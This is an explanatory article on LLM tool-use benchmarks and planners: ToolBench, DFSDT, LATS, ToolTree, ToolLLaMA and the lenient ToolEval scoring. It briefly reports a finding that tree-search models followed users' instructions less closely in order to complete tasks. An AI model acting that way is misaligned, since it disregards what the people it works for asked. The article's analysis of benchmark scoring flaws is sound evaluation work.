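The rules for writing requests also excluded some of the most ordinary ones, such as "What's the weather in London?", which is too short and, if the API accepts a city name, needs only one call. Requests that depend on a user's own accounts are probably missing too, because a RapidAPI key does not give access to anyone's calendar, inbox or bank account. The published samples mostly ask for information, while RestBench's Spotify tasks and Agent-Diff's workplace tasks require a model to change a user's data.

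Qin and colleagues say that human evaluation found the requests highly diverse and that they covered many practical situations, but they give no figures. Their prompt asked for a mixture of polite and direct requests on subjects such as the user's family, friends and company, so some variety in wording is likely. Iskander and colleagues did not measure diversity. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that requests written by a language model, including those in their own dataset, may not resemble the way people really ask for things.

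ToolBench's breadth is still useful for testing whether a model can read documentation it has not seen before or find a suitable API among thousands. The benchmark does not measure how often a model would satisfy real users, because its requests were not chosen to represent what those users want.

### The other ToolBench

Two months before Qin and colleagues released their dataset, researchers at the AI company SambaNova published a different benchmark, also called ToolBench. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023) asked in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* whether open models could match GPT-4 at using software. None of the tools in their benchmark comes from the RapidAPI crawl.

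| Tool | Functions | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWeather | 9 | 100 |
| The Cat API | 6 | 100 |
| Home Search | 15 | 100 |
| Trip Booking | 20 | 120 |
| Google Sheets | 108 | 70 |
| VirtualHome (simulated household activities) | 40 | 100 |
| WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 2 | 100 |
| Tabletop (robot control) | 32 | 105 |

Each test case has a goal and a correct sequence of calls. For most of the tools, Xu and colleagues run the model's calls and check the outcome, so a model can succeed with a different sequence. On Home Search, where the user is looking for a house to buy, GPT-4 succeeded in 77% of cases given only the documentation, while the open model LLaMA-30B failed every time. Xu and colleagues then trained LLaMA-30B on examples generated from hand-written templates and added sample solutions and clearer instructions to the prompt, which raised its success rate to 87%. GPT-4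 reached 98% with the same additions to its prompt but no training. The extra material took a developer about a day per tool.

A score on Xu and colleagues' benchmark can't be compared with a pass rate on Qin and colleagues' ToolBench. The quickest way to tell which one a paper means is to look at how it divides its results. Sets I1 to I3 and G1 to G3 come from Qin and colleagues' RapidAPI dataset, while tasks such as Home Search and Google Sheets come from Xu and colleagues' benchmark.

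Liu and colleagues' *ToolGate* confuses the RapidAPI dataset with Xu and colleagues' benchmark. An appendix correctly gives the dataset's size as 16,464 APIs in 49 categories, but says it also includes a "classic task set" of eight tool environments, such as OpenWeather, VirtualHome and WebShop, with about 100 tasks each. Those environments are from Xu and colleagues' benchmark, and they have 2 to 108 functions each, not the 7 to 15 stated in the appendix. The mistake does not seem to affect the results in *ToolGate*, which reports ToolBench scores only for G1, G2 and G3.

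Steel.dev's online registry of benchmarks probably contains a similar mix-up. Its *ToolBench* page describes Qin and colleagues' dataset but gives the number of tasks as 2,746, which is the number of examples Qin and colleagues list for Xu and colleagues' ToolBench in a table comparing the two.

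## DFSDT: letting the model back up and try another call

Qin and colleagues kept only the solution paths that passed, so the cost of building ToolBench depended on how often ChatGPT succeeded. In linear runs, ChatGPT passed only 35.3% of requests, so about two thirds of its attempts would have been discarded.

Qin and colleagues attributed the failures to two faults of the linear run. The first is error propagation, in which one mistake leads to more, as in the loops of wrong calls from their pilot studies. The second is limited exploration, in which the model follows one of many possible directions and never tries the others, even if the first fails. Their remedy was DFSDT, a depth-first search-based decision tree.

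### How the search works

The tree starts from the user's request. Each node below it is one step, made up of a thought, an API call and the response. A program outside the model stores the tree and decides which part of it to show the model. In outline:

```
explore(node):
    repeat until the budget runs out:
        show the model the path from the request to this node
        if it has already tried other steps from here:
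            list them and ask for a different one
        the model writes a thought and a call
        if the call is "Finish" with an answer:
            stop the whole search and keep this path
        if the call is "Finish" by giving up:
            go back to the node above
        otherwise:
            send the call, store the response as a new node
            explore(new node)
```

The model decides when to give up. The program then returns to an earlier point and adds a message that previous attempts failed, with a list of the steps the model took from there and an instruction to take a different one. Without this message, the model might well make the same choice again. The system prompt tells the model that it can't return to an earlier state, because the program does that.

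In a textbook depth-first search, the model would write several candidate steps at each node, rank them and follow the best. Ranking *n* candidates by comparing them in pairs takes roughly *n* log *n* comparisons, each a paid query to the model. Qin and colleagues found that the candidate the model wrote first usually ranked highest anyway, so they dropped the ranking. In DFSDT, the model writes one step, follows it, and writes an alternative only if it returns to that node. This is a pre-order traversal, so the program visits each node as soon as it reaches it.

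If the model never gives up, DFSDT is the same as a linear run, so a three-step request takes three queries. Ranking two candidates at each step would take nine, because each step needs two queries to write the candidates and one to compare them.

Breadth-first search, the main alternative, extends every branch by one step before going deeper, so it explores many partial paths before it completes any. Qin and colleagues needed only one working path per request, and depth-first search can stop at the first one it finds.

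A depth-first search that stops at the first answer goes all the way down its first branch and, if that branch ends in a wrong answer, returns it. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) calls this the initial-commitment problem. In that paper's experiments, depth-first search often finished sooner than a rival method but was less accurate. DFSDT has the same weakness because its search ends when the model gives a final answer, even if that answer is wrong.

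### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose a user wants a hotel in Houston. The model can call two hotel services, A and B, and an API that converts a city into a location ID. Service A's endpoint is down. The numbers show the order in which the model writes the steps.

```
Request: find a hotel in Houston
└─ 1  look up Houston             → location ID
   ├─ 2  list hotels, service A   → 404 error
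   │  └─ 3  give up
   └─ 4  list hotels, service B   → three hotels
      └─ 5  Finish with an answer
```

The search takes five queries to the model and three web requests. The location lookup happens only once, because the program returns to step 1 with the ID still in the conversation.

Starting from scratch would be less efficient. The failed attempt takes three queries and a successful second one at least three more, for a total of at least six queries and four web requests, and the model might choose service A again. In a breadth-first search with two alternatives at each step, the model would write two first steps and four second steps before reaching any answer, so it would need at least seven queries.

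A linear run could do better than any of these by calling service B after the 404, for a total of four queries. The linear format allows this, so DFSDT helps only when the model fails to recover by itself.

Backing up does not undo changes that earlier calls made on the web service. If step 2 booked a room, the booking would still exist after the program returned to step 1. Ye, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Decision-Making Agent with Learning Internal Utility Judgment*, list this as a limitation of their own search method, which would need a way to undo such actions. The problem matters little for ToolBench, where most requests seem to ask for information, but an abandoned branch in one of RestBench's Spotify tasks could leave an unwanted playlist behind.

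### The equal-cost test

DFSDT uses more queries than a single linear run, so a higher pass rate could come from the extra attempts alone. Qin and colleagues therefore added a third method, which repeats linear runs until they have used as many queries as DFSDT and counts as a pass if any run succeeds. All three methods used ChatGPT.

| Method | I1 (one tool) | I2 (same category) | I3 (same collection) | Average |
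|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear run | 37.8% | 40.6% | 27.6% | 35.3% |
| Repeated linear runs, equal cost | 49.4% | 49.4% | 34.6% | 44.5% |
| DFSDT | 58.0% | 70.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |

Repetition alone accounts for about a third of DFSDT's gain over a single run. It accounts for more than half of the gain on single-tool requests (11.6 of 20.2 points) but only a fifth on I3. This fits the idea that retries help when the first run failed by chance, while requests that combine several tools require the model to do something different.

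The remaining 19 points may not all come from better tool use. Qin and colleagues' scoring rule counts some searches as passes even when the model tries every API and finds nothing, and the gain was smaller in later tests with simulated APIs that don't fail.

In their main experiment, Qin and colleagues ran other models with and without DFSDT. With DFSDT, the average pass rate rose from 57.2% to 71.1% for GPT-4, from 16.5% to 43.1% for text-davinci-003 and from 6.8% to 22.6% for Claude 2. ChatGPT with DFSDT reached 64.8%, higher than GPT-4 without it. GPT-4, the strongest model, gained the fewest percentage points.

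Ye and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Qin's, ran a similar comparison on 500 requests from I2, also with ChatGPT.

| Method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| One linear run | 16.6% |
| Three linear runs | 31.2% |
| Reflexion (retries with written reflections) | 26.6% |
| Breadth-first search | 38.0% |
| Depth-first search | 45.6% |
| DFSDT | 50.2% |
| RaDAgent (Ye and colleagues' method) | 61.9% |

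DFSDT again beat repeated runs, though it scored 20 points lower than it did on I2 in Qin and colleagues' test. Reflexion did worse than three independent attempts, so telling the model about its failures was not enough by itself.

DFSDT's advantage over a linear run depends on how many queries are allowed. Ye and colleagues capped ChatGPT queries at various levels between 30 and 300. At low caps, breadth-first search, depth-first search and DFSDT did no better than a linear run.

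They also recorded which errors occurred anywhere in each search and how often the model still solved the task.

| Error | Three linear runs: tasks affected | Solved anyway | DFSDT: tasks affected | Solved anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing parameters | 41.2% | 14.8% | 62.5% | 41.0% |
| Call to an API that doesn't exist | 14.2% | 25.4% | 31.5% | 38.9% |

DFSDT runs into more errors because it tries more calls, but it recovers from a larger share of them. Only 3% of its tasks involved an inaccessible tool, such as one returning a 404 or 500 error, so in this test the search mostly helped the model recover from its own bad calls. The 3% may be too low, since some APIs report a failure with a success code.

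In *ToolPlanner* (2024), models that used tree search had higher pass rates but followed the user's instructions less closely, apparently because they would do whatever completed the task.

### Planners that score each step

DFSDT does not measure how promising a branch is and relies on the model to decide when to give up on it. Several later planners estimate a value for each step and use it to decide where to search next.

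Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Their planner, LATS, makes repeated attempts at a task. For each step it stores an average value and a count of visits, and it chooses the next step to explore by the highest score on this formula:

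```
score = value + w × √( ln(visits to the parent) / visits to this step )
```

The second term favours steps that the search has rarely visited, and `w` sets how strongly. Suppose `w` is 1 and the search has visited a node four times. Step A has a value of 0.6 after three visits, and step B has 0.4 after one. A scores 0.6 + 0.68 = 1.28 and B scores 0.4 + 1.18 = 1.58, so the search tries B next even though A has the higher value so far.

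In LATS, the model rates each step after seeing the response to its call. If an attempt fails, the model writes a reflection that goes into later prompts. Zhou, Yan and colleagues tested LATS on question answering, programming, a simulated shop and a number puzzle, but not on ToolBench or RestBench.

RaDAgent, a planner by Ye and colleagues, rates complete attempts with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. The model compares two attempts and picks the better one, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped, because language models tend to be sensitive to order. Each attempt starts at 0. If one attempt wins both comparisons against another that is also at 0, it rises to 25 and the other falls to −25. Earlier steps get a weighted average of the ratings below them in the search tree, and the search is more likely to continue from highly rated steps. RaDAgent makes 20 attempts and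 returns the one with the highest rating.

Ye and colleagues reported RaDAgent's results on RestBench using Song and colleagues' correct path rate. RaDAgent scored 84.0% on TMDB and 80.7% on Spotify, compared with 65.0% and 72.3% for RestGPT running on ChatGPT. Correct path rate doesn't penalise extra calls, which favours RaDAgent because it makes many of them.

*ToolTree* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) scores each call twice. A language model first rates how useful a call is likely to be, from 0 to 1, and the planner drops the call without sending it if the rating is below 0.3. After the response arrives, the model rates the call again, and a rating below 0.4 closes that branch. The search makes up to 60 attempts.

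Yang and colleagues compared ToolTree with earlier methods on both benchmarks, giving every method the same budget. These are the pass rates with GPT-4o:

| Method | ToolBench | RestBench, TMDB | RestBench, Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (linear) | 52.4% | 62.4% | 53.3% |
| DFSDT | 54.9% | 66.6% | 55.5% |
| LATS | 59.3% | 68.3% | 61.3% |
| ToolTree | 61.3% | 72.4% | 60.9% |

The paper's headline "69.04 pass rate" for ToolBench is the average of this 61.3% and a 76.8% win rate, which measures how often a judge preferred ToolTree's solution to a baseline's. The RestBench scores also come from an LLM judge, so they aren't comparable with Ye and colleagues' correct path rates or Song and colleagues' human evaluations.

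In Yang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, DFSDT's lead over a linear run on ToolBench was only 2.5 points, compared with 19.3 in Qin and colleagues' equal-cost test. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the lead was 4.5 points. GPT-4o may recover from its mistakes more often than ChatGPT did in 2023. But Yang and colleagues also restricted calls to public test servers and virtual endpoints supplied with the benchmarks, which may fail less often than live APIs. Their results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

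The planners that score steps kept a larger lead. ToolTree beat the linear run on ToolBench by 8.9 points with GPT-4o and 7.9 with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o both guided the search and judged the result, so its judgments might have been biased toward its own choices. Yang and colleagues checked this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash guide the search while GPT-4o still judged, and the score rose from 69.0 to 72.7.

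On a sample of ToolBench tasks, 25.8% of the GPT-4o ratings that guide ToolTree led to the wrong decision, but correcting all of them would have raised the success rate only from 51.9% to 54.7%. Yang and colleagues explain that the search revisits steps many times, so single mistakes average out. By contrast, *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning*, an earlier study of database queries and mathematics, found that tree search beat re-ranking complete answers only when the judge was at least 90% accurate. In that study, tree search also took 10 to 20 times as long as having the model correct its answer repeatedly.

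ToolTree is slower than a linear run and usually faster than LATS. Most of its advantage appears when the limit is between 16 and 64 steps. Above that, all the methods level off.

Other planners narrow the search in advance. *NaviAgent* (2025) builds a graph of which tools work together and searches that. With DeepSeek-V3 on ToolBench, it scored 50.3% when it searched without pruning and 55.2% when a heuristic guided the search. *Tool-Planner* (2024) groups ToolBench's APIs into 1,800 clusters by similar function and plans over the clusters.

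### A* search on the other ToolBench

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023) also report results on "ToolBench" in *ToolChain*, but they used Xu and colleagues' benchmark of eight tools, not the RapidAPI dataset. They measured the success rate on four of the tools: Home Search, Trip Booking, Google Sheets and VirtualHome.

Their planner adapts A* search, a standard method for finding the cheapest route through a network. It always extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost:

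```
f = g + h
g = cost of the steps so far
h = estimated cost of the steps still needed
```

A step scores better if the model proposes it often when asked several times, and if it resembles steps in a stored collection of successful plans. To estimate how much work remains, the model generates the rest of the plan. The estimate is lower if two of four steps in the generated plan are complete than if only one is. The estimate also depends on where similar steps appeared in the stored plans.

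| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (linear) | 59.3% | 69.6% |
| Depth-first search | 59.5% | 69.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 64.8% | 72.1% |
| ToolChain | 68.5% | 74.7% |

Monte Carlo tree search took roughly five times as long as ToolChain, because it plays out each plan to the end before scoring it. Some of ToolChain's lead comes from its collection of successful plans, which grows during the test, so later tasks can benefit from earlier ones. When ToolChain scored past steps without these stored plans, its average with GPT-3.5 fell from 68.5% to 65.5%.

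Depth-first search did almost no better than a linear run. The search wasn't exactly DFSDT, but the result suggests that backing up helps less with a few carefully chosen tools than with thousands of uneven ones.

### Whether reasoning models still need it

Qin, Ye, Yang and their colleagues all tested DFSDT on models that answer without reasoning at length first. Reasoning models may do some of the searching themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes how researchers train models on the results of an external search, so that the models learn to explore alternatives without a separate program.

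A model that reasons before it acts can reject a bad plan without making a call, but it has to call the API to learn that an endpoint is down or that a parameter needs a different date format. External search should therefore remain most useful for failures that appear only after a call and that the model doesn't handle within a linear run.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. *LLM-First Search* (2025) tested the reasoning model o3-mini with several search methods on number puzzles and Sudoku. On the harder Sudoku grids, letting the model guide its own exploration beat Monte Carlo tree search by a wide margin. The search method therefore still mattered for a reasoning model, but puzzles, unlike real APIs, have no unreliable endpoints.

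*ToolSearcher* (2026) tested how well three general-purpose models selected tools on StableToolBench, a later version of ToolBench's test, with their built-in reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning brought no overall improvement, possibly because it led the models to search for functions the request did not need. The experiment did not measure whether the models completed the tasks.

DFSDT has remained a common baseline, including in *ToolLIFT* (2026), where it represents planners that need no training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it passed between 48.8% and 75.3% of ToolBench requests, depending on the model and the set. But on MCP-Universe, a newer benchmark of tools that use the Model Context Protocol, it succeeded in only 11% to 20% of navigation tasks and 12% to 27% of code repository management tasks.

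## ToolLLaMA: what training on ToolBench achieved

Qin and colleagues built ToolBench to see whether an open model could learn to use tools as well as ChatGPT. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on it and called the result ToolLLaMA.

### How the training worked

LLaMA-2 can process at most 4,096 tokens at once. ToolBench allows up to 1,024 tokens per API response, so four long responses would fill that window even without the documentation. Qin and colleagues doubled the limit to 8,192 tokens with positional interpolation. LLaMA-2 gives every token a position number, and it performs poorly with numbers higher than those in its original training. Positional interpolation halves each number, so the 8,000th token gets position 4,000, which is within the original training range.

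The training examples were conversations with the same inputs and outputs that ChatGPT had. Qin and colleagues did not know how ChatGPT arranges function descriptions internally, so they included the descriptions in ToolLLaMA's prompt as text. They trained on the data twice and kept the version that did best on a separate development set. They describe all 126,486 solution paths as training data, although Iskander and colleagues put the number used to train the published model at about 73,000.

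### The API retriever

Qin and colleagues built their API retriever on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The retriever turns each request and each API's documentation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Training moved a request's embedding closer to those of the APIs that ChatGPT had listed for it and further from those of a few other APIs. For a new request, the retriever returns the APIs whose embeddings are most similar to the request's.

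They scored it with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a search for putting relevant results near the top:

```
credit for a relevant API at rank r = 1 / log2(r + 1)
NDCG = credit earned / credit for a perfect ranking
```

A relevant API gets 1 point at the top of the list, 0.63 in second place and 0.43 in fourth. If a request has two relevant APIs and the retriever ranks them first and fourth, the ranking gets 1.43 points. A perfect ranking would get 1.63, so the score is 1.43 divided by 1.63, or 0.88, which the table shows as 88. NDCG@5 covers the first five results and NDCG@1 only the first.

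| Method | I1 (NDCG@5) | I2 (NDCG@5) | I3 (NDCG@5) | Average NDCG@5 | Average NDCG@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 19.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 58.8 | 30.7 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| ToolBench retriever | 89.7 | 77.9 | 87.1 | 84.9 | 78.0 |

The comparison favours the ToolBench retriever because it was trained on requests that ChatGPT wrote in the same way as the test requests, and OpenAI's general-purpose model was not. The APIs counted as relevant are also just the ones ChatGPT was given when it wrote the request, so a retriever gets no credit for finding an equally good weather API from another provider.

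The ToolBench retriever nevertheless performed well in a later comparison. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolOmni*, searched the whole collection of more than 16,000 APIs and reported scores that average 78.0 at five results for the retriever and 38.7 for a newer OpenAI embedding model. Their system, which writes its own search queries and can search up to four times, scored higher than the retriever at one and three results but slightly lower at five.

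### Three levels of unfamiliarity

Qin and colleagues tested ToolLLaMA on three kinds of new material:

- new requests for tools in the training data
- new tools from categories in the training data
- new tools from categories missing from the training data

ToolLLM ran all three tests on single-tool requests (I1) but fewer on I2 and I3, because training requests in those sets already combine several tools. The six resulting test groups apparently had 200 requests each, except for I3, which had 100. Every model received the reference APIs, which are the ones ChatGPT had been given when it wrote the request.

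| Test group | ChatGPT | ToolLLaMA | ToolLLaMA with retrieved APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1, new requests | 54.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| I1, new tools | 65.0% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| I1, new categories | 60.5% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| I2, new requests | 75.0% | 77.0% | 81.5% |
| I2, new categories | 71.5% | 77.0% | 68.5% |
| I3, new requests | 62.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% |

These are pass rates with DFSDT. ToolLLaMA did no worse on new categories than on tools it had trained on. The groups might differ in difficulty, but the results of ChatGPT, which had no ToolBench training, are a rough check on that. ToolLLaMA did not fall behind ChatGPT as the material became less familiar. With 200 requests in a group, a gap of less than about ten points could be due to chance.

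This is good evidence that ToolLLaMA learned to work from documentation, but the test is narrower than "new categories" suggests because only the APIs were new. ChatGPT wrote the test requests from the same prompts as the training requests, so they have the same length and style and combine several needs in the same way.

### Scores against other models

| Model | Pass rate, linear run | Pass rate, DFSDT | Gain from search | Win rate, DFSDT |
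|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% | 13.9 | 70.4% |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0% | 66.7% | 37.7 | 60.0% |
| ChatGPT | 40.2% | 64.8% | 24.6 | 64.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 16.5% | 43.1% | 26.6 | 46.3% |
| Claude 2 | 6.8% | 22.6% | 15.8 | 43.5% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Alpaca | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Win rates are against ChatGPT in a linear run, with ties split evenly.

Qin and colleagues concluded that ToolLLaMA nearly matched ChatGPT, its teacher model. ToolLLaMA's pass rate was 1.9 points higher, a difference too small to be meaningful, and its win rate was 4.3 points lower. The scoring rule for pass rates also counts some unsolved requests as passes, and later researchers could not reproduce ToolLLaMA's scores.

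### Retrieved APIs against reference APIs

In practice, models aren't given the right APIs in advance, so Qin and colleagues also tested ToolLLaMA with the retriever's top five. Its pass rate was 67.3%, slightly higher than the 66.7% with the reference APIs, and its win rate rose from 60.0% to 63.1%. They attribute the improvement to the many APIs with similar functions in the collection, which sometimes let the retriever find a better one than ChatGPT had been given.

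The small average gain was uneven across the groups. Retrieval helped most on new requests for familiar tools in I1 and I2, but it lowered ToolLLaMA's score by 1.5 and 8.5 points on the two groups with new categories. The retriever may therefore handle unfamiliar APIs less well than ToolLLaMA does, though the groups are too small to be sure.

Huang and colleagues made the same comparison using the solvable pass rate, which leaves out tasks that no model could be expected to solve. ToolLLaMA again did about as well with retrieved APIs (43.3%) as with the reference ones (42.9%). GPT-3.5 fell from 53.0% with the reference APIs to 42.4% with the retrieved ones. If the retriever were mainly finding better APIs, GPT-3.5 should have benefited too.

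### The transfer test on APIBench

Qin and colleagues next tested ToolLLaMA, without further training, on APIBench, the collection of calls that load machine-learning models. They gave it one function to call, whose inputs were the chosen API, the code to invoke it and a description of the output. They compared ToolLLaMA with two versions of Gorilla, a model of similar size that Patil and colleagues had trained on APIBench, one with documentation in its training prompts and one without.

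Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the share of calls that were hallucinations.

| Model and source of documentation | Hugging Face | TorchHub | TensorHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA, ToolBench retriever | 16.8% / 10.6% | 51.2% / 15.7% | 40.6% / 6.5% |
| Gorilla trained without documentation, BM25 | 10.5% / 46.9% | 44.6% / 17.2% | 34.3% / 20.6% |
| Gorilla trained with documentation, BM25 | 15.7% / 6.4% | 50.0% / 5.9% | 41.9% / 2.8% |
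| ToolLLaMA, correct documentation | 88.8% / 8.7% | 85.9% / 14.1% | 88.6% / 7.4% |
| Gorilla trained without documentation, correct documentation | 44.4% / 52.9% | 59.1% / 39.3% | 83.2% / 13.0% |
| Gorilla trained with documentation, correct documentation | 89.3% / 7.0% | 93.0% / 7.0% | 94.2% / 2.0% |

ToolLLaMA was more accurate than the version of Gorilla trained without documentation in every comparison. When ToolLLaMA and the version trained with documentation both had to search for the right documentation, ToolLLaMA was about a point ahead on Hugging Face and TorchHub and about a point behind on TensorHub. Its narrow leads may be due to the search, because ToolLLaMA used the trained retriever and Gorilla used keyword matching. When both had the correct documentation, Gorilla was more accurate on all three hubs, by between 0.5 and 7.1 points. This version of Gorilla also hallucinated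 less than ToolLLaMA in every case.

ToolLLaMA had never seen this kind of API, so coming close to a specialist on the specialist's own dataset is still a good result. But it needed the right documentation to do so. On Hugging Face, its accuracy was 88.8% when it was given the correct entry and 16.8% when the retriever had to find it, so retrieval caused most of the failures in the second case. The task is also much simpler than ToolBench's, since a model with the correct entry in its prompt needs to write only one call.

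### What the data taught and what search added

Vicuna and Alpaca, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned for general conversation, passed 0% of the test instructions, even after extensive work on their prompts. DFSDT didn't help them, because a model that can't make a valid call can't benefit from search. ToolLLaMA passed 29.0% in linear runs. The difference is a rough measure of what ToolLLaMA learned from the data, presumably the call format, how to fill in parameters from documentation and when to finish. It is rough because Qin and colleagues don't report a score for LLaMA-2 7B before this training.

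Search then added 37.7 points, more than for any other model in the table. In linear runs, ToolLLaMA was 11 points behind ChatGPT, its teacher, and it caught up only when it could back up and try again. It probably gained more partly because it made more mistakes that another attempt could fix. Extra attempts alone would also have produced some of the gain, as they did for ChatGPT, but no test compared ToolLLaMA's linear and search runs at equal compute. The lenient scoring rule may also account for some of the gain.

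Huang and colleagues gave every model at most six rounds of tool calls, which leaves little room for search. With the reference APIs, ToolLLaMA scored ten points below GPT-3.5, a gap similar to the one between the linear runs in 2023. They tested the second release of ToolLLaMA, which its model card, *ToolLLaMA-2-7b-v2*, describes as trained on a newer version of ToolBench's data. The first release scored 21.9%, about half as much as the second.

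ToolLLaMA was also easily distracted by irrelevant APIs. Its score on I3 requests fell from 39.3% to 20.5% when Huang and colleagues added 15 plausible but wrong APIs to the prompt. Training on ToolBench had taught it much more about using the APIs it was given than about ignoring those it didn't need.

### Open-weight models in 2026

LLaMA-2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. In 2023, it was notable for a 7-billion-parameter open model to perform nearly as well as ChatGPT. By October 2026, the best open-weight models were close to the best closed ones on some tests of tool calling.

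One such test is Scale AI's MCP-Atlas, which has 1,000 human-written tasks that run on 36 real MCP servers. A task usually needs three to six calls, and the model chooses from 10 to 25 tools, some of them distractors. An LLM judge compares the final answer with a list of claims, and the model passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit. The closed models Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 88.1% and 87.2% of tasks. Qwen3.8, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists as open-weight, passed 84.5%, 84.2% and 82.3%. Each score has a margin of about two points either way.

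Meta has since narrowed the gap further, or closed it, with an open-weight model released in October (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). LLM Reference's *MCP-Atlas* lists a top score of 89.2%, taken from a Meta model card on the day of the release, so the score is probably the new model's.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider on some other tasks. *BioStudyBench* (2026) gave models data and tools to answer 25 questions from recent biomedical studies. Open-weight models averaged 70% and closed ones 89%. GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 81.3%, while three of the four closed models scored more than 93%.

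These open-weight models are also far larger than ToolLLaMA. The biggest version of Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than 300 times as many. Models of ToolLLaMA's size have improved too. The 4-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues trained scored 54.7% with the reference APIs, slightly more than GPT-3.5. But models of this size remain weak at chains of dependent calls. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best scored 53.9% on *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, which checks calls by their syntax trees, as APIBench does. On NESTFUL, where a model must work out one call's parameters from earlier calls, none scored above 10.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically for this problem reached 38.8%.

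## ToolEval and AnyTool: how unsolved tasks were counted as passes

ToolLLaMA's pass rates came from ToolEval, an LLM judge that Qin and colleagues built on ChatGPT. They could not use an answer key because the APIs were live and requests could be solved in many ways. Human judges would have been slow, since the experiment covered seven models, with and without search, on 1,100 test requests.

ToolEval gave credit for many requests that the model had not solved. *AnyTool* (Du, Wei and Zhang, 2024) found that a system given randomly chosen APIs could score 99.0% under ToolEval's rules.

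### The rules for a pass

The judge first decides whether the request is solvable. Qin and colleagues count a request as solvable if, for example, at least one of the provided APIs might help with it, and as unsolvable if all the APIs are irrelevant or the request contains invalid information, such as an email address that doesn't exist. The judge then looks at how the model ended its solution path.

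| How the path ends | Solvable request | Unsolvable request |
|---|---|---|
| The answer fully resolves the request | Pass | Pass |
| The model gives up after trying all the APIs and learning nothing useful | Pass | Pass |
| The model gives up after a few calls, or after an API returned useful information | Fail | Pass |
| The answer is a refusal, after the model tried all the APIs and learned nothing useful | Pass | Pass |
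| The answer is a refusal, although an API returned useful information | Fail | Pass |
| The model invents an answer and claims success | No specific rule | Fail |

The judge returns "unsure" if it can't determine whether an answer resolves a solvable request. ToolEval collects at least four verdicts on each path and takes the majority.

There is a case for crediting refusals, because if none of the APIs can help, the best a model can do is say so, and a benchmark that counted that as a failure would reward invented answers. But the resulting pass rate mixes the ability to solve requests with the ability to recognise unsolvable ones. It also depends heavily on whether the judge correctly identifies which requests are solvable.

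*Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) includes a request that is hard to classify as solvable or unsolvable. A user organising a film festival wants award-winning videos from Vimeo, people to invite as judges, and a streaming link for a particular YouTube video. The Vimeo APIs were down during the experiment, so the best response was the YouTube link alone. That answer fails as incomplete if the request is judged solvable, and the published rules don't cover an honest partial answer if it is judged unsolvable.

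Later papers describe the rules differently. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that an unsolvable request passes whatever the model answers, and that most "unsure" cases are decided at random. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* describes a version in which giving up always fails but any final answer to an unsolvable request passes. Some of these differences may exist because the released evaluation code departed from the published rules. In the first version of the ToolLLM paper, a path passed as long as the model finished with an answer within its budget.

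### The rules for a win

The win rate compares two solution paths for the same request. A path that passed automatically beats one that failed. If both passed or both failed, ChatGPT chooses between them using six criteria from Qin and colleagues:

- how much of the necessary information the answer contains
- how accurately it describes what the model did and what failed
- how well it explains a failure
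- how many milestones the model reached
- how many potentially useful APIs it tried
- how few calls it repeated, if both paths used the same number of APIs

Errors in the pass rate carry over to the win rate because a pass always beats a fail. The criterion that rewards trying more APIs also favours DFSDT over a linear run, whether or not the extra calls helped.

### Two formulas for the pass rate

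Du and colleagues summarised the original scoring in one formula and proposed another:

```
old pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)

new pass rate = solved / (solved + unsolved)
```

The old formula simplifies the published rules, since it also passes invented answers to unsolvable requests. The new formula leaves out the judge's decision about solvability. Instead, people check the requests in advance and keep only those that some API in the collection can answer. GPT-4 then decides whether each answer solves its request.

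Suppose systems A and B attempt the same 100 requests, all of which people have confirmed are solvable. Each system has to find its own APIs, and B's search is much worse.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calls the request unsolvable with the APIs found | 20 | 60 |
| Solved | 30 | 15 |
| Unsolved | 50 | 25 |
| **Old pass rate** | **50%** | **75%** |
| **New pass rate** | **30%** | **15%** |

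Under the old formula, A passes 20 + 30 = 50 requests and B passes 60 + 15 = 75. B solves half as many requests but scores higher because its bad search makes more requests look impossible. The new formula counts requests without suitable APIs as unsolved, so A scores 30 out of 100 and B scores 15.

The 99.0% score for random APIs is an extreme case of system B. When Du and colleagues gave the judge APIs chosen at random for each request, GPT-4 called nearly every request unsolvable, and the old formula counted those requests as passes.

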